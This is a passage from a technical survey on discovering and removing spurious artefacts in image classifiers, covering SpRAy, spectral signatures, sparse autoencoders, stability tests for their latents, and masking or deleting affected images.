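Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy with little data and a very strong link between the artefact and the class. Many correction methods need a label for each image showing whether it contains the artefact, so they ran those methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They report that SpRAy struggled with complex features and with severe imbalance between the groups. They know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy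 for producing these labels, except labelling by hand.

### Outliers in activations

Security researchers have a similar problem when they search training data for planted backdoors. Two of their methods use only activations and need no relevance maps.

Spectral signatures, a method from Tran and colleagues, looks for outliers among the images that share a class label. Let $a(\mathbf{x}_i)$ be the activations of a chosen layer for image $\mathbf{x}_i$, written as a vector, and let $\hat{a}$ be the average over the class. From the differences $a(\mathbf{x}_i) - \hat{a}$ one computes a covariance matrix, whose top singular vector $v$ is the direction in which the activations vary most. The outlier score of an image is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

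$$o_i = \big( (a(\mathbf{x}_i) - \hat{a}) \cdot v \big)^2.$$

Tran and colleagues delete the images with the highest scores and retrain the network. The search takes little compute, since it needs one forward pass per image and a standard matrix computation per class.

Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed in 2018, splits the activations of each class into two clusters. It then checks whether either cluster shows signs of holding poisoned images, such as being unusually small.

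Anders and colleagues tested whether spectral signatures would also find a natural artefact. They added the same grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels to images in two versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one version, they imitated a natural artefact by adding the patch to a quarter of the aeroplane images and leaving the labels unchanged. In the other, they imitated a backdoor by adding it to 10% of all images and changing their labels to "airplane". They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen image with the patch scores higher than one without it. The AUC was 1.0 for the backdoor but barely above 0.5, the level of random guessing, for the imitated natural artefact.

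This is probably because a backdoor has to override an image's valid features, whereas a natural artefact appears alongside them. A frog labelled "airplane" because of the patch therefore stands out from ordinary aeroplanes, while the activations of an aeroplane with a patch stay close to those of other aeroplanes.

Whether the score can detect a natural artefact depends on how many images contain it and how far it shifts their activations. Suppose a share $p$ of a class's images contain the pattern, and it shifts their activations by a distance $d$ in one direction. This adds $p(1-p)d^2$ to the variance in that direction. If the largest unrelated variation in the class, perhaps between aeroplanes in the air and on the ground, has a variance of 1, the top singular vector follows the pattern only if $p(1-p)d^2$ is greater than 1. So $d$ must exceed about 2.3 if a quarter of the images contain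 the pattern, and about 10 if one in a hundred does. A weaker pattern has almost no effect on the score, even if the classifier uses it.

The comparison is imperfect because the two datasets had different numbers of images with the patch, and both networks classified fewer than half of the unaltered validation images correctly. A network that had hardly learned to use the patch would also have left little to detect. Still, the difference between 1.0 and 0.5 is large, and the reason for it applies to activation clustering too. When a class is split into only two clusters, the split will probably follow the largest natural difference between the images.

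### Factorising the activations

A pattern too weak to dominate the top singular vector may still show up in another direction in the activations, so it makes sense to extract many directions and examine each one.

Matrix factorisation does this. Put the activations of $n$ images in a matrix $A$, with a row for each image and a column for each of the layer's $m$ units, and look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

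$$A \approx UV.$$

Each of the $k$ rows of $V$ is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of units. The entries of $U$ give the strength of each direction in each image. In principal component analysis, the directions are at right angles and are ordered by how much variation they explain, so the first is the vector that spectral signatures uses. Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative entries in $U$ or $V$, so each image is a sum of parts with nothing subtracted, which often makes the parts easier to recognise. CRAFT (Fel et al., 2023) applies this kind of factorisation to the activations of cropped pieces of images, so a direction can correspond to part of an object.

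Neuhaus and colleagues used principal components to look for artefacts in ImageNet classifiers. As Pahde and colleagues describe it, they kept the top 128 components and ranked them by how confidently the model classified images in which each one was strong. People then examined the highest-ranked components. The ranking saves the most work when a class has many harmless components, because a person has to examine even a harmless component to rule it out.

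Pahde and colleagues point out two drawbacks of using factorisation to find artefacts. First, someone has to inspect the directions to find which, if any, represents the artefact. Second, the factorisation is guided only by the statistics of the activations, so the artefact may not have a direction of its own. The ruler might share one with hair, for example, and removing that direction would affect both.

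### Sparse autoencoders

Principal component analysis cannot find more directions than the layer has units, but a network may represent many more features as overlapping combinations of units. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that can separate these combinations. It rewrites each activation vector using many units called latents, only a few of which are active at once.

Let $\mathbf{x}$ now stand for an activation vector. An encoder turns it into a list of latent activations $\mathbf{z}$, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from them:

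$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W^{\top}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = D\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}.$$

Each column of $D$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets many of the latents to zero. Training adjusts $W$, $D$, $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to minimise the average of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda R(\mathbf{z}).$$

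The first term is small when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The second penalises active latents, often by summing their activations, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Training uses no labels and leaves the classifier's parameters unchanged.

Some autoencoders use a TopK function instead of a penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. If the encoder computes 0.2, 1.5, −1.1 and 0.9 for four latents and $k$ is 2, only 1.5 and 0.9 remain. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, criticise the common designs for discarding negative values, because a feature with two opposite ends, such as male and female, then needs two latents. Their version keeps the $k$ values furthest from zero, here 1.5 and −1.1. They tested it only on language models, but images also have features with two ends. An ordinary autoencoder would probably need one latent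 for unusually bright X-rays and another for unusually dark ones, and an owner who found only the first would remove only half of the artefact.

For images, researchers mostly apply sparse autoencoders to vision transformers. These networks divide an image into square patches and compute an activation vector for each patch and one for a class token, which gathers information from the whole image. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains sparse autoencoders on the vectors of randomly sampled patches. The resulting latents have an activation for each patch, so they show roughly where a pattern is, whereas latents trained on the class token show only whether the image contains the pattern.

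To find out what a latent represents, one collects the images or patches that activate it most and looks for what they have in common. In *BlueGlass* (2025), a person examined the 64 strongest examples of each latent in an object detection model. One latent that responded to hands contributed to the model's predictions of knives and mobile phones, even in some images where the knife or phone was absent or hard to see.

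Strong examples can be misleading because they show only the top of a latent's range. A latent whose 64 strongest examples are all hands may also respond weakly to bare arms or anything skin-coloured. Many latents have no obvious meaning, and retraining the autoencoder can produce different latents.

### Finding unlabelled artefacts with latents

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) searched for patterns in CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and captions that measures how well an image fits a text. They trained TopK autoencoders with 30,000 latents, 64 of them active at a time, on the class tokens of ImageNet's training images. For one of the larger versions of CLIP, 17,455 latents were active often enough to analyse.

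Nobody can examine that many latents in detail, so Dreyer and colleagues named them automatically. They used a second CLIP model to average each latent's strongest examples and find the ImageNet category name that best fitted the average. The latents received 5,363 different names, compared with fewer than 500 for the directions from principal component analysis. But for most latents, the strongest examples did not look much alike. Latents with higher activations were easier to interpret (correlation 0.75), so an artefact whose latent activates weakly is more likely to go unrecognised.

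A name tells an owner what a latent responds to and not whether the model uses it. To measure that, Dreyer and colleagues estimated how much the output $y$ would fall if latent $j$, with activation $a_j$, were set to zero:

$$R_j \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}.$$

They checked these estimates by deleting latents in order of estimated importance. CLIP's output fell faster than with any other ordering they tried.

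They then looked for latents that were unusually relevant when CLIP misclassified an image. For each ImageNet class, they recorded how relevant each latent usually is to images of that class. When CLIP confidently assigned an image of something else to the class, they flagged any latent whose relevance was more than three standard deviations above its usual level. After inspecting the flagged latents by hand, they counted over 220 failures. These include spurious correlations, but also words with two meanings, such as "crane", compound names, such as "Egyptian cat", and writing that appears in the image, so not all of them are artefacts of the kind that SpRAy finds.

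The strongest evidence comes from a smaller experiment on skin lesions. Dreyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise melanoma from the output of a medical version of CLIP, and a sparse autoencoder to analyse it. Two of the latents most relevant to the prediction "not melanoma" responded to a red or pink hue in the background. To test whether the classifier relied on the hue, they changed the amount of red in the test images. Accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions, because the classifier had been using redness as evidence that a lesion was harmless.

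On average, the two latents accounted for 4.9% and 2.8% of the output. An owner who ignored every latent below 5% would have missed a shortcut that can lower accuracy on cancers by 20 percentage points. The red hue is also an attribute feature, so sparse autoencoders can find features that the masking step of Xu and colleagues' procedure cannot remove.

### Connections between features

More recently, Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained cross-layer transcoders on vision transformers to study how features in different layers connect. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations of one layer, whereas a cross-layer transcoder takes the input to one part of each layer and predicts the outputs of that part and its counterparts in later layers. Its weights therefore indicate how strongly a feature in an early layer promotes one in a later layer. Chen and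 colleagues multiply this strength by how often the two features are active together, because many pairs of features have large weights between them but rarely occur in the same image.

To find a spurious correlation, they choose the feature that most influences the prediction of a class and look at the earlier features that feed into it. They flag an earlier feature as spurious if it is strongly connected to the chosen feature but seldom appears in images of the class. In an ImageNet classifier, they flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which earlier research had also found.

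Chen and colleagues describe their method as automatic discovery without human annotation, and as the first work to look for spurious correlations without domain knowledge. SpRAy, introduced in 2019, had much the same aim. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a person must still inspect the features to interpret them. They show results for only two classes, so it is unclear how often the rule raises false alarms.

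A more basic problem is that the rule assumes the artefact is rare in the reference images of the class. Chen and colleagues took these images from ImageNet and two other collections to avoid relying on a single biased source. But if nearly all available pictures of freight cars had graffiti, the rule would classify graffiti as a legitimate sign of a freight car. It would make the same mistake with the watermark at a hospital whose only images come from the scanner that adds it.

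Chen and colleagues also compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders on Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Switching off the transcoder's background features raised accuracy on waterbirds in front of land from 48% to 71%, while two kinds of sparse autoencoder reached 53% and 56%. This suggests that the transcoder represented the background more completely. But they selected the features by comparing images with land and water backgrounds, so this part of the work needed annotations.

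### Choosing a method

An owner who suspects a few classes can start with SpRAy, because it requires no extra training and its clusters come with the images that support them. It is worth running on both the pixels and an intermediate layer. A sparse autoencoder takes more work to train and interpret, but the same one can be used for many classes and requests. All of these methods need access to the network's internal activations, so they won't work on a model that its owner can use only through an online service.

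| Method | Patterns it suits | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpRAy on input maps | Marks in a fixed place, such as a source tag, border or watermark | Images with class labels, some with the pattern and some without | Activations and weights, for a forward and a backward pass per image |
| SpRAy on relevances inside the network | Objects that vary in position, such as a ruler, and complex patterns such as a bare upper body | As above | As above, with a choice of layer |
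| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | Planted triggers on images with changed labels | The training images with the labels used in training | Activations of one layer |
| Matrix factorisation | Patterns that account for a noticeable share of the variation | Images, with class labels only for ranking the directions | Activations of one layer |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many specific patterns, and attributes such as a colour cast | A large set of images without labels, and class labels for finding unexpected influence | Activations for training, and gradients for measuring influence |
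| Cross-layer transcoder | Features that strongly affect a class but rarely appear in it | A large set of images, and reference images of the class in which the artefact is rare | Activations of every layer of a transformer |

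## Testing whether a discovered pattern is real

A latent with a clear name, or a cluster of similar relevance maps, only suggests what the classifier may have learned. Before unlearning anything, the owner should check that the pattern isn't an accident of one training run and that the classifier relies on it. Most research on how discovery fails concerns sparse autoencoders for language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Autoencoders for images are trained with much the same objective and probably fail in similar ways, but the percentages may differ.

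### Different seeds find different latents

An autoencoder starts training from random parameters set by a number called the seed. If the latents corresponded to a fixed set of features in the network, the seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changing only the seed.

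An autoencoder's latents have no natural order, so comparing two autoencoders requires pairing their latents. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the rebuilt activation vector. Paulo and Belrose compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings matched it with the same latent in the other autoencoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

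By this measure, two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their latents. Two with about 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Training more autoencoders raised the share of latents with a match only slowly. With nine, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. Yet its similarity to its assigned partner in the other autoencoder was only 0.10. So the fact that a latent is easy to interpret is not evidence that another run would find it.

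Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of individual latents by training 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, another small language model. For each latent $i$ they estimated a reappearance rate

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of other autoencoders, here 95, and $X_i$ is how many of them contain a latent whose decoder direction has a similarity of at least 0.7 with that of latent $i$. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The unstable latents also mattered less. Removing four times as many of them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones.

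An unstable latent can still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable latents differ from run to run but lie largely in the same lower-dimensional region of activation space. Suppose that rulers and hairs in skin photographs both vary within one plane. One autoencoder might have a latent for each, while another has two latents that both mix them. The plane would then reappear reliably even though the individual latents would not. In an artificial dataset with 20 features crowded into a single plane, latents for these features reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while latents for the 80 other features nearly always did. An owner with an unstable latent should therefore also compare the spaces that groups of related latents span across runs.

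The usual similarity threshold of 0.7 is loose. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so a latent exactly halfway between perpendicular directions for rulers and hairs would count as a match for both.

Few owners will train 96 autoencoders, and a handful gives only a rough estimate of how often a latent reappears. A latent with a true reappearance rate of 0.47 has a 5% chance of appearing in four out of four new runs. A latent that fails the test may still represent a real pattern, particularly a rare artefact. In GPT-2, unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so a latent for a patch that appears in a few images may be unstable even though the classifier uses the patch.

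### More data and more constrained training

Small datasets make the problem worse. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with a reference trained on 500 million. For two designs trained on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, the table shows the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of inputs, and ReLU is the older design with a sparsity penalty.

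| Activation vectors | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction came close to the reference long before the latents did. Even at 5 million vectors, pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder gave the same partner for two thirds of the BatchTopK latents, but a partner found both ways may still have little in common with the latent. In one ReLU pair with moderate similarity, the latent from the small run responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

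A second run on 500 million vectors with another seed would show how much of the remaining gap comes from ordinary variation between runs. The reported agreement may also be too high. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index number in both autoencoders, which is unlikely among thousands of latents unless the runs started from the same parameters. If they did, independent runs would probably agree even less.

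A clinic with 10,000 skin photographs, each divided into 196 patches, has fewer than 2 million patch vectors. Patches and tokens aren't directly comparable, but an autoencoder trained on these vectors may reconstruct them well and still learn latents that few other runs would reproduce.

The stability of the latents also depends on the autoencoder's design. Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.3% of the latents in a ReLU autoencoder were unstable, against 9.8% in a TopK one with similar sparsity. But the ReLU autoencoder's reconstruction captured 83% of the variation in the activations, against 89% for the TopK one, and the variation it missed could include a weak artefact.

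Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, propose to reduce seed dependence by tying the two directions of each latent together. Let $w_i$ be the encoder direction of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder direction. In ordinary autoencoders the product $w_i \cdot d_i$ is close to 1 for many latents and close to 0 for many others, and the latents near 1 are more likely to have a close counterpart in another autoencoder (correlation 0.65). Aligned training makes the product equal 1 for every latent by defining

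$$w_i = z_i + \frac{1 - z_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\, d_i,$$

where $z_i$ is a vector that training can change freely. If $d_i$ is (1, 0) and $z_i$ is (0.2, 0.5), for example, the fraction is 0.8 and $w_i$ is (1, 0.5), whose product with $d_i$ is 1. The constraint removes some of the freedom that lets different seeds lead to different solutions.

Throughout training, latents from aligned runs were on average more similar to their nearest counterparts under another seed. This is encouraging, but Brzozowski and Chung report the similarity only as an average, so it is unclear how many latents became reproducible or whether the rare ones did. They tested two small language models and no image networks.

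They also argue that archetypal autoencoders, an earlier proposal for stabilising latents in vision models, appeared stable only because the runs shared their starting values. Anyone repeating a discovery should therefore vary every source of randomness. Paulo and Belrose kept the data order fixed, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, so both sets of figures cover only the effect of the initial parameters.

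Xu and colleagues' identifier model starts from random parameters too, and their results don't show whether a second identifier would also have had a mouth filter.

### Splitting and absorption

The number of latents or groups affects what counts as one pattern. In a larger autoencoder, a latent for mathematics may split into latents for algebra and geometry. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Leask and colleagues showed that latents vary with the size of the autoencoder and argued that they are not canonical units of analysis. An owner who finds a latent for rulers may find that it covers only wooden ones, and rulers printed on paper may have a separate latent.

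Splitting is fairly harmless if the owner notices it, because removing both latents removes the whole pattern. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a related failure that is harder to notice. It arises when one feature always comes with another. For example, every image with a certain clinic's printed ruler also contains a ruler. The autoencoder can then merge the general feature into the latent for the specific one, so the general latent stays inactive on those images.

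Merging the features lowers the sparsity penalty without worsening the reconstruction. Suppose the two features are perpendicular directions $f_0$ and $f_1$ of length 1, and an image contains both. With a separate latent for each, both latents have an activation of 1, so a penalty on the sum of activations is 2. A merged latent points along $f_0 + f_1$, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, so it can reconstruct the same vector exactly on its own with an activation of about 1.41. In a small simulation with four features, Chanin and colleagues' autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, the autoencoder merged them as described.

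Chanin and colleagues found a latent in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B that responds to words beginning with S but not to "short", which has its own latent. They tested whether the "short" latent had absorbed the first letter by setting that latent to zero while the model was naming the first letter of "short". This had a far larger effect than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the "starts with S" direction and repeated the test, so the model had been getting the first letter from that part.

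Researchers found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. Absorption is a danger for unlearning when the absorbed cases form a group. If the general ruler latent is inactive for one clinic, an owner who relies on it will unlearn rulers everywhere except at that clinic.

A probe can help detect the problem. A person labels a sample of images for the suspected pattern, and the owner trains a simple classifier to predict those labels from the single most useful latent, then from the best two, and so on. Chanin and colleagues treat a jump in accuracy as a sign of splitting. For the first letter L, accuracy jumped when the second latent was added, because one latent covered the lower-case letter and the other the capital. An absorbing latent may cover too few images to cause a visible jump, so it also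 helps to check the labelled images on which the main latent is inactive. This requires some annotation, but far less than labelling the whole training set. First letters are unusually easy to label because a program can do it.

### Plausible features in random networks

Even a latent that makes sense and covers its pattern completely may not reflect anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the parameters of language models with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained autoencoders on the activations of these randomized models and asked another language model to describe a sample of the latents. They scored each description by how well it predicted which tokens activated the latent.

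For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave a token a new random representation each time it appeared, which destroyed any consistent link between the text and the activations. The overlap probably occurs because the text already has a sparse structure, which a random network passes on or even strengthens.

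In smaller models, however, scores were lower for the random versions than for the trained ones, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores distinguished trained from random single-layer networks. Latents from random models mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that a good average score doesn't prove that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones.

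Stability across seeds is a better indicator that a pattern is real than how well its description scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, even though descriptions of the latents could still score well.

Images contain simple structure, such as colours and edges, that even random filters in an early layer respond to. An autoencoder for an untrained skin classifier could therefore easily have a latent for photographs with a red cast. The red cast would be real, and the latent might be good at finding the affected images, but it wouldn't show whether a trained classifier had learned to use redness.

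*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) partly randomizes the autoencoder instead. In one baseline, every decoder direction kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. Descriptions of this baseline's latents scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and the baseline did about as well as they did in tests of finding and editing concepts.

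This baseline is less random than it appears. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, which is far more than chance in 2,304 dimensions. When the decoder directions were fixed, the reconstruction captured 58% of the variation instead of 85%, and editing scores fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. The results still undermine using these scores as proof of a discovery, because even the fixed directions did better than expected for arbitrary ones.

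### Patterns that discovery misses

The opposite error is to find nothing and conclude that the classifier has no shortcut. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, the autoencoders captured about 71% of the variation. Yet three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and TopK, the best, recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were the most common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss an artefact that appears in only a few hundred images out of a million.

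Patterns without clear edges are also easy to miss. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three kinds of signal in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They trained classifiers on images in which the signal appeared only with one class, $j$. To make sure that a classifier had learned the shortcut, they took images that it did not assign to class $j$, added the signal $s$, and measured how often the prediction changed to $j$:

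$$\text{score} = P\big(f(\mathbf{x}+s) = j \;\big|\; f(\mathbf{x}) \neq j\big).$$

Here $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the predicted class and $\mathbf{x}+s$ is the image with the signal added. They studied classifiers that scored above 0.85 and compared them with normal ones that scored below 0.1 on every signal.

Relevance maps and similar explanations revealed the tag and the stripes when users knew what to look for, but they were less effective for the blur. They also made a normal classifier appear to depend on a planted signal when it did not.

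Adebayo and colleagues imitated a user who does not know about the signal by comparing the two kinds of classifier using explanations of clean images. The explanations did not reliably distinguish the classifiers. This is a harsh test, since a map of an image without a tag cannot highlight the tag. SpRAy and sparse autoencoders process many training images, including those with the artefact, so the result is weaker evidence against these methods than against inspecting a few maps.

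Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and told only some of them about possible spurious signals. None of the explanation methods tested helped the uninformed participants detect the problem. Only one method helped the informed participants. It measures the classifier's reliance on a concept the user chooses, and it helped only when the signal was visible. The participants were not running a systematic search, but discovery also ends with a person looking at examples, and that person may not recognise that a blur is what the examples share.

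*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues instead that some explanations may be effective for unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to compare kinds of explanation on this task. The disagreement is a good reason for owners to measure how well a method works on their own images.

### Names that fit only the strongest examples

A name based on a latent's strongest examples can be too narrow or too broad. For example, "hands" would be too narrow if the latent also responded weakly to bare arms, and "starts with S" is too broad for a latent that does not respond to "short". Both errors affect unlearning because the owner removes what the latent responds to but reports removing what the name describes.

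Automated tests detect names that are too narrow better than names that are too broad. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, one language model describes a latent from up to 15 of its strongest examples. Another then uses the description to predict which of 100 new texts activate the latent. Half of the texts activate it at varying strengths, and the other half are random texts that don't. If "hands" is too narrow, some of the activating texts will be about arms, and the second model will wrongly predict that they don't activate the latent.

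The random half is a weak check for names that are too broad. Suppose 5% of skin photographs contain a ruler and the "ruler" latent misses a tenth of those. About one in 190 inactive photographs would show a ruler, so a random sample of 50 would have a 77% chance of containing none. In that case, the latent would appear to match its name perfectly. A better sample would include inactive photographs chosen because they resemble the active ones or because they activate a similar latent from another run.

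### A test procedure

Four tests cover most of these failures. Intervening usually takes the least compute for a single latent because it requires no new training. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each autoencoder on 500 million tokens, so four repeats at that scale would take about two days. Planting a pattern also requires retraining the classifier.

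1. **Intervene on the feature.** Set the latent to zero in images where it is active and record how the classifier's output changes. Do the same with other latents that are active about as often and as strongly, since removing anything will have some effect. Then edit the images themselves, by pasting the suspected pattern into some and covering it in others. If zeroing the latent matters but pasting in a ruler does not, "ruler" is probably the wrong name. If pasting in a ruler changes the output but not the latent, another latent may have absorbed part of the pattern.
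2. **Repeat the discovery.** Use new seeds, a different order of the data, and half and twice as many latents or groups. Look for the pattern each time, and compare groups of related latents if no single one reappears.
3. **Compare with a random network.** Replace the classifier's parameters with random ones of the same mean and variance, and repeat the discovery on the same images. Directions in the two networks are not comparable, so check whether any latent in the random network is active on the same images as the one under suspicion.
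4. **Plant a known pattern.** Add a mark to a share of one class's images, retrain the classifier, and confirm with Adebayo and colleagues' score that it relies on the mark. Then have someone who doesn't know what the mark is run the discovery. Repeat this with fainter, rarer and more diffuse patterns until the method fails.

Anders and colleagues tested spectral signatures on a network that may hardly have learned the planted patch. They could have settled this doubt by confirming that the network relied on the patch before searching for it. If a classifier scores high on the planted mark and the method still misses it, the failure is due to the method.

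| Test | What it can catch | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Features the classifier does not use, wrong names, and some absorption | Patterns nobody has found |
| Repetition | Accidents of one run, and splitting | Errors that recur in every run, such as a rare pattern that is always missed |
| Random network | Features that come from the images or the network's design rather than from learning | Learned features that do not affect the predictions, and wrong names |
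| Planted pattern | Patterns that are too rare, faint or diffuse for the method | Natural artefacts unlike the planted ones |

A successful intervention is stronger evidence that a pattern is real if the owner chose the latent before running the test. In the editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, training selects a combination from tens of thousands of latents. With so many to choose from, some combination may work even if no individual latent is meaningful. The owner should therefore choose the latent using one set of images and test the intervention on another.

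Planting synthetic tags is the only direct way to estimate how often the method misses a pattern, but a crisp tag is easier to find than most natural artefacts. Finding every planted tag is therefore weak evidence that no blur or colour cast remains. The estimate also applies to a retrained classifier rather than the one in use.

None of the four tests can show whether a pattern is legitimate, because the valid swimming-trunks clusters that ranked above the artefact could pass them all. That decision has to come before the owner marks any images, particularly since faulty labels from SpRAy can also spoil the later correction.

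## Marking the instances that carry the pattern

Marking starts when a person chooses which pattern to remove. Xu and colleagues picked a feature map in the identifier model that responds to the mouth. They do not say how they recognised it, but presumably they looked at feature maps over a sample of portraits, as they did with the birds.

The decision can also depend on the class. Water is a shortcut for recognising a duck but a legitimate sign of a lake, so the owner should settle both what the pattern looks like and which classes it is misleading for. The owner can then either delete every image that contains the pattern or keep the images and mask the region where it appears.

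### Deleting whole images

Xu and colleagues tried deletion as a baseline, using CelebA's label for a slightly open mouth instead of the identifier model to choose the portraits. In one test they deleted every portrait with an open mouth and fine-tuned the baldness classifier on the rest for 50 passes. The accuracy of predicting whether a mouth was open did not fall, which they attribute to the remaining portraits still showing closed mouths. In another test they deleted both the portraits labelled "open" and those labelled "not open", then tried to retrain from scratch. Every portrait has one of these labels, so no data remained and the accuracy was zero.

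The zero follows from the set-up, since deletion cannot remove a feature that every image contains. The other result may also be less informative than it seems. These experiments usually measure mouth information by the accuracy of the adversary, a separate network that takes images as input, not the classifier's activations. If Xu and colleagues used that measure here too, fine-tuning the classifier could not have changed the adversary's accuracy.

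Deletion is more practical for an artefact that appears in a minority of images. The source tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues found was in about a fifth of the horse photographs, so deleting those would leave about four fifths of the class. But deletion also removes everything else in those pictures. If they all came from one photographer who specialised in show jumping, the classifier might lose most of its examples of jumping horses. Deletion also makes the affected class rarer in the training data, which can shift the classifier's predictions.

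### Masking a region

Masking keeps the image and its class label. Xu and colleagues' algorithm enlarges the chosen feature map to the size of the image and removes every pixel at which the enlarged map is not zero. Let $M$ be a mask with a 1 at every pixel to remove and a 0 elsewhere. If removing a pixel means setting it to zero, the masked image is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = (1 - M) \odot \mathbf{x},$$

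where $\odot$ multiplies the two grids position by position.

Late feature maps are coarse, so the holes are large. If the map has 7 by 7 cells and the image has 224 by 224 pixels, each cell corresponds to a 32-by-32-pixel square. One active cell deletes 1,024 pixels, or about 2% of the image, and six delete about 12%. In a tightly cropped portrait, a block of two by three cells could easily cover the chin and the tip of the nose as well as the mouth.

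The algorithm specifies only a resize, but the method of enlargement also affects how many pixels are deleted. The figures above assume that each cell is copied into a square. Bilinear interpolation, a common alternative, blends neighbouring cells, so a single active cell produces non-zero values over a square of up to 64 by 64 pixels. Under the rule that any non-zero value counts, that cell would delete up to 4,096 pixels, or about 8% of the image.

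That rule has no threshold, so an activation of 0.01 deletes as much as an activation of 5. If the identifier's filters respond weakly to unrelated content, as ordinary filters do, those responses also delete parts of the picture. The rule also makes sense only if negative values in the map have already been set to zero. The raw output of a convolutional layer is hardly ever exactly zero, so applying the rule to it would delete almost the whole picture.

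A threshold would make the holes smaller, but setting it too high would leave the edges of the pattern visible. The owner can choose the threshold by drawing the correct region by hand in a few dozen images and comparing it with the region each threshold deletes. Using the whole group of filters instead of one, and deleting only the positions where most of the group is active, would probably also help.

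Even a perfectly drawn mask does damage if the pattern covers something needed for classification. For example, a ruler may cross the edge of a skin lesion, and the shape of that edge is part of the diagnosis. Pahde and colleagues warn that masking such regions can remove important information. It is then safer to delete the image or use a correction that leaves the pixels unchanged.

### What the hole can give away

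A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so any removed pixels must be replaced with something, and the replacement can influence the prediction. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 classified a partly blacked-out flatworm as a crossword puzzle, apparently because of the pattern of black squares. Across many images, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to its content.

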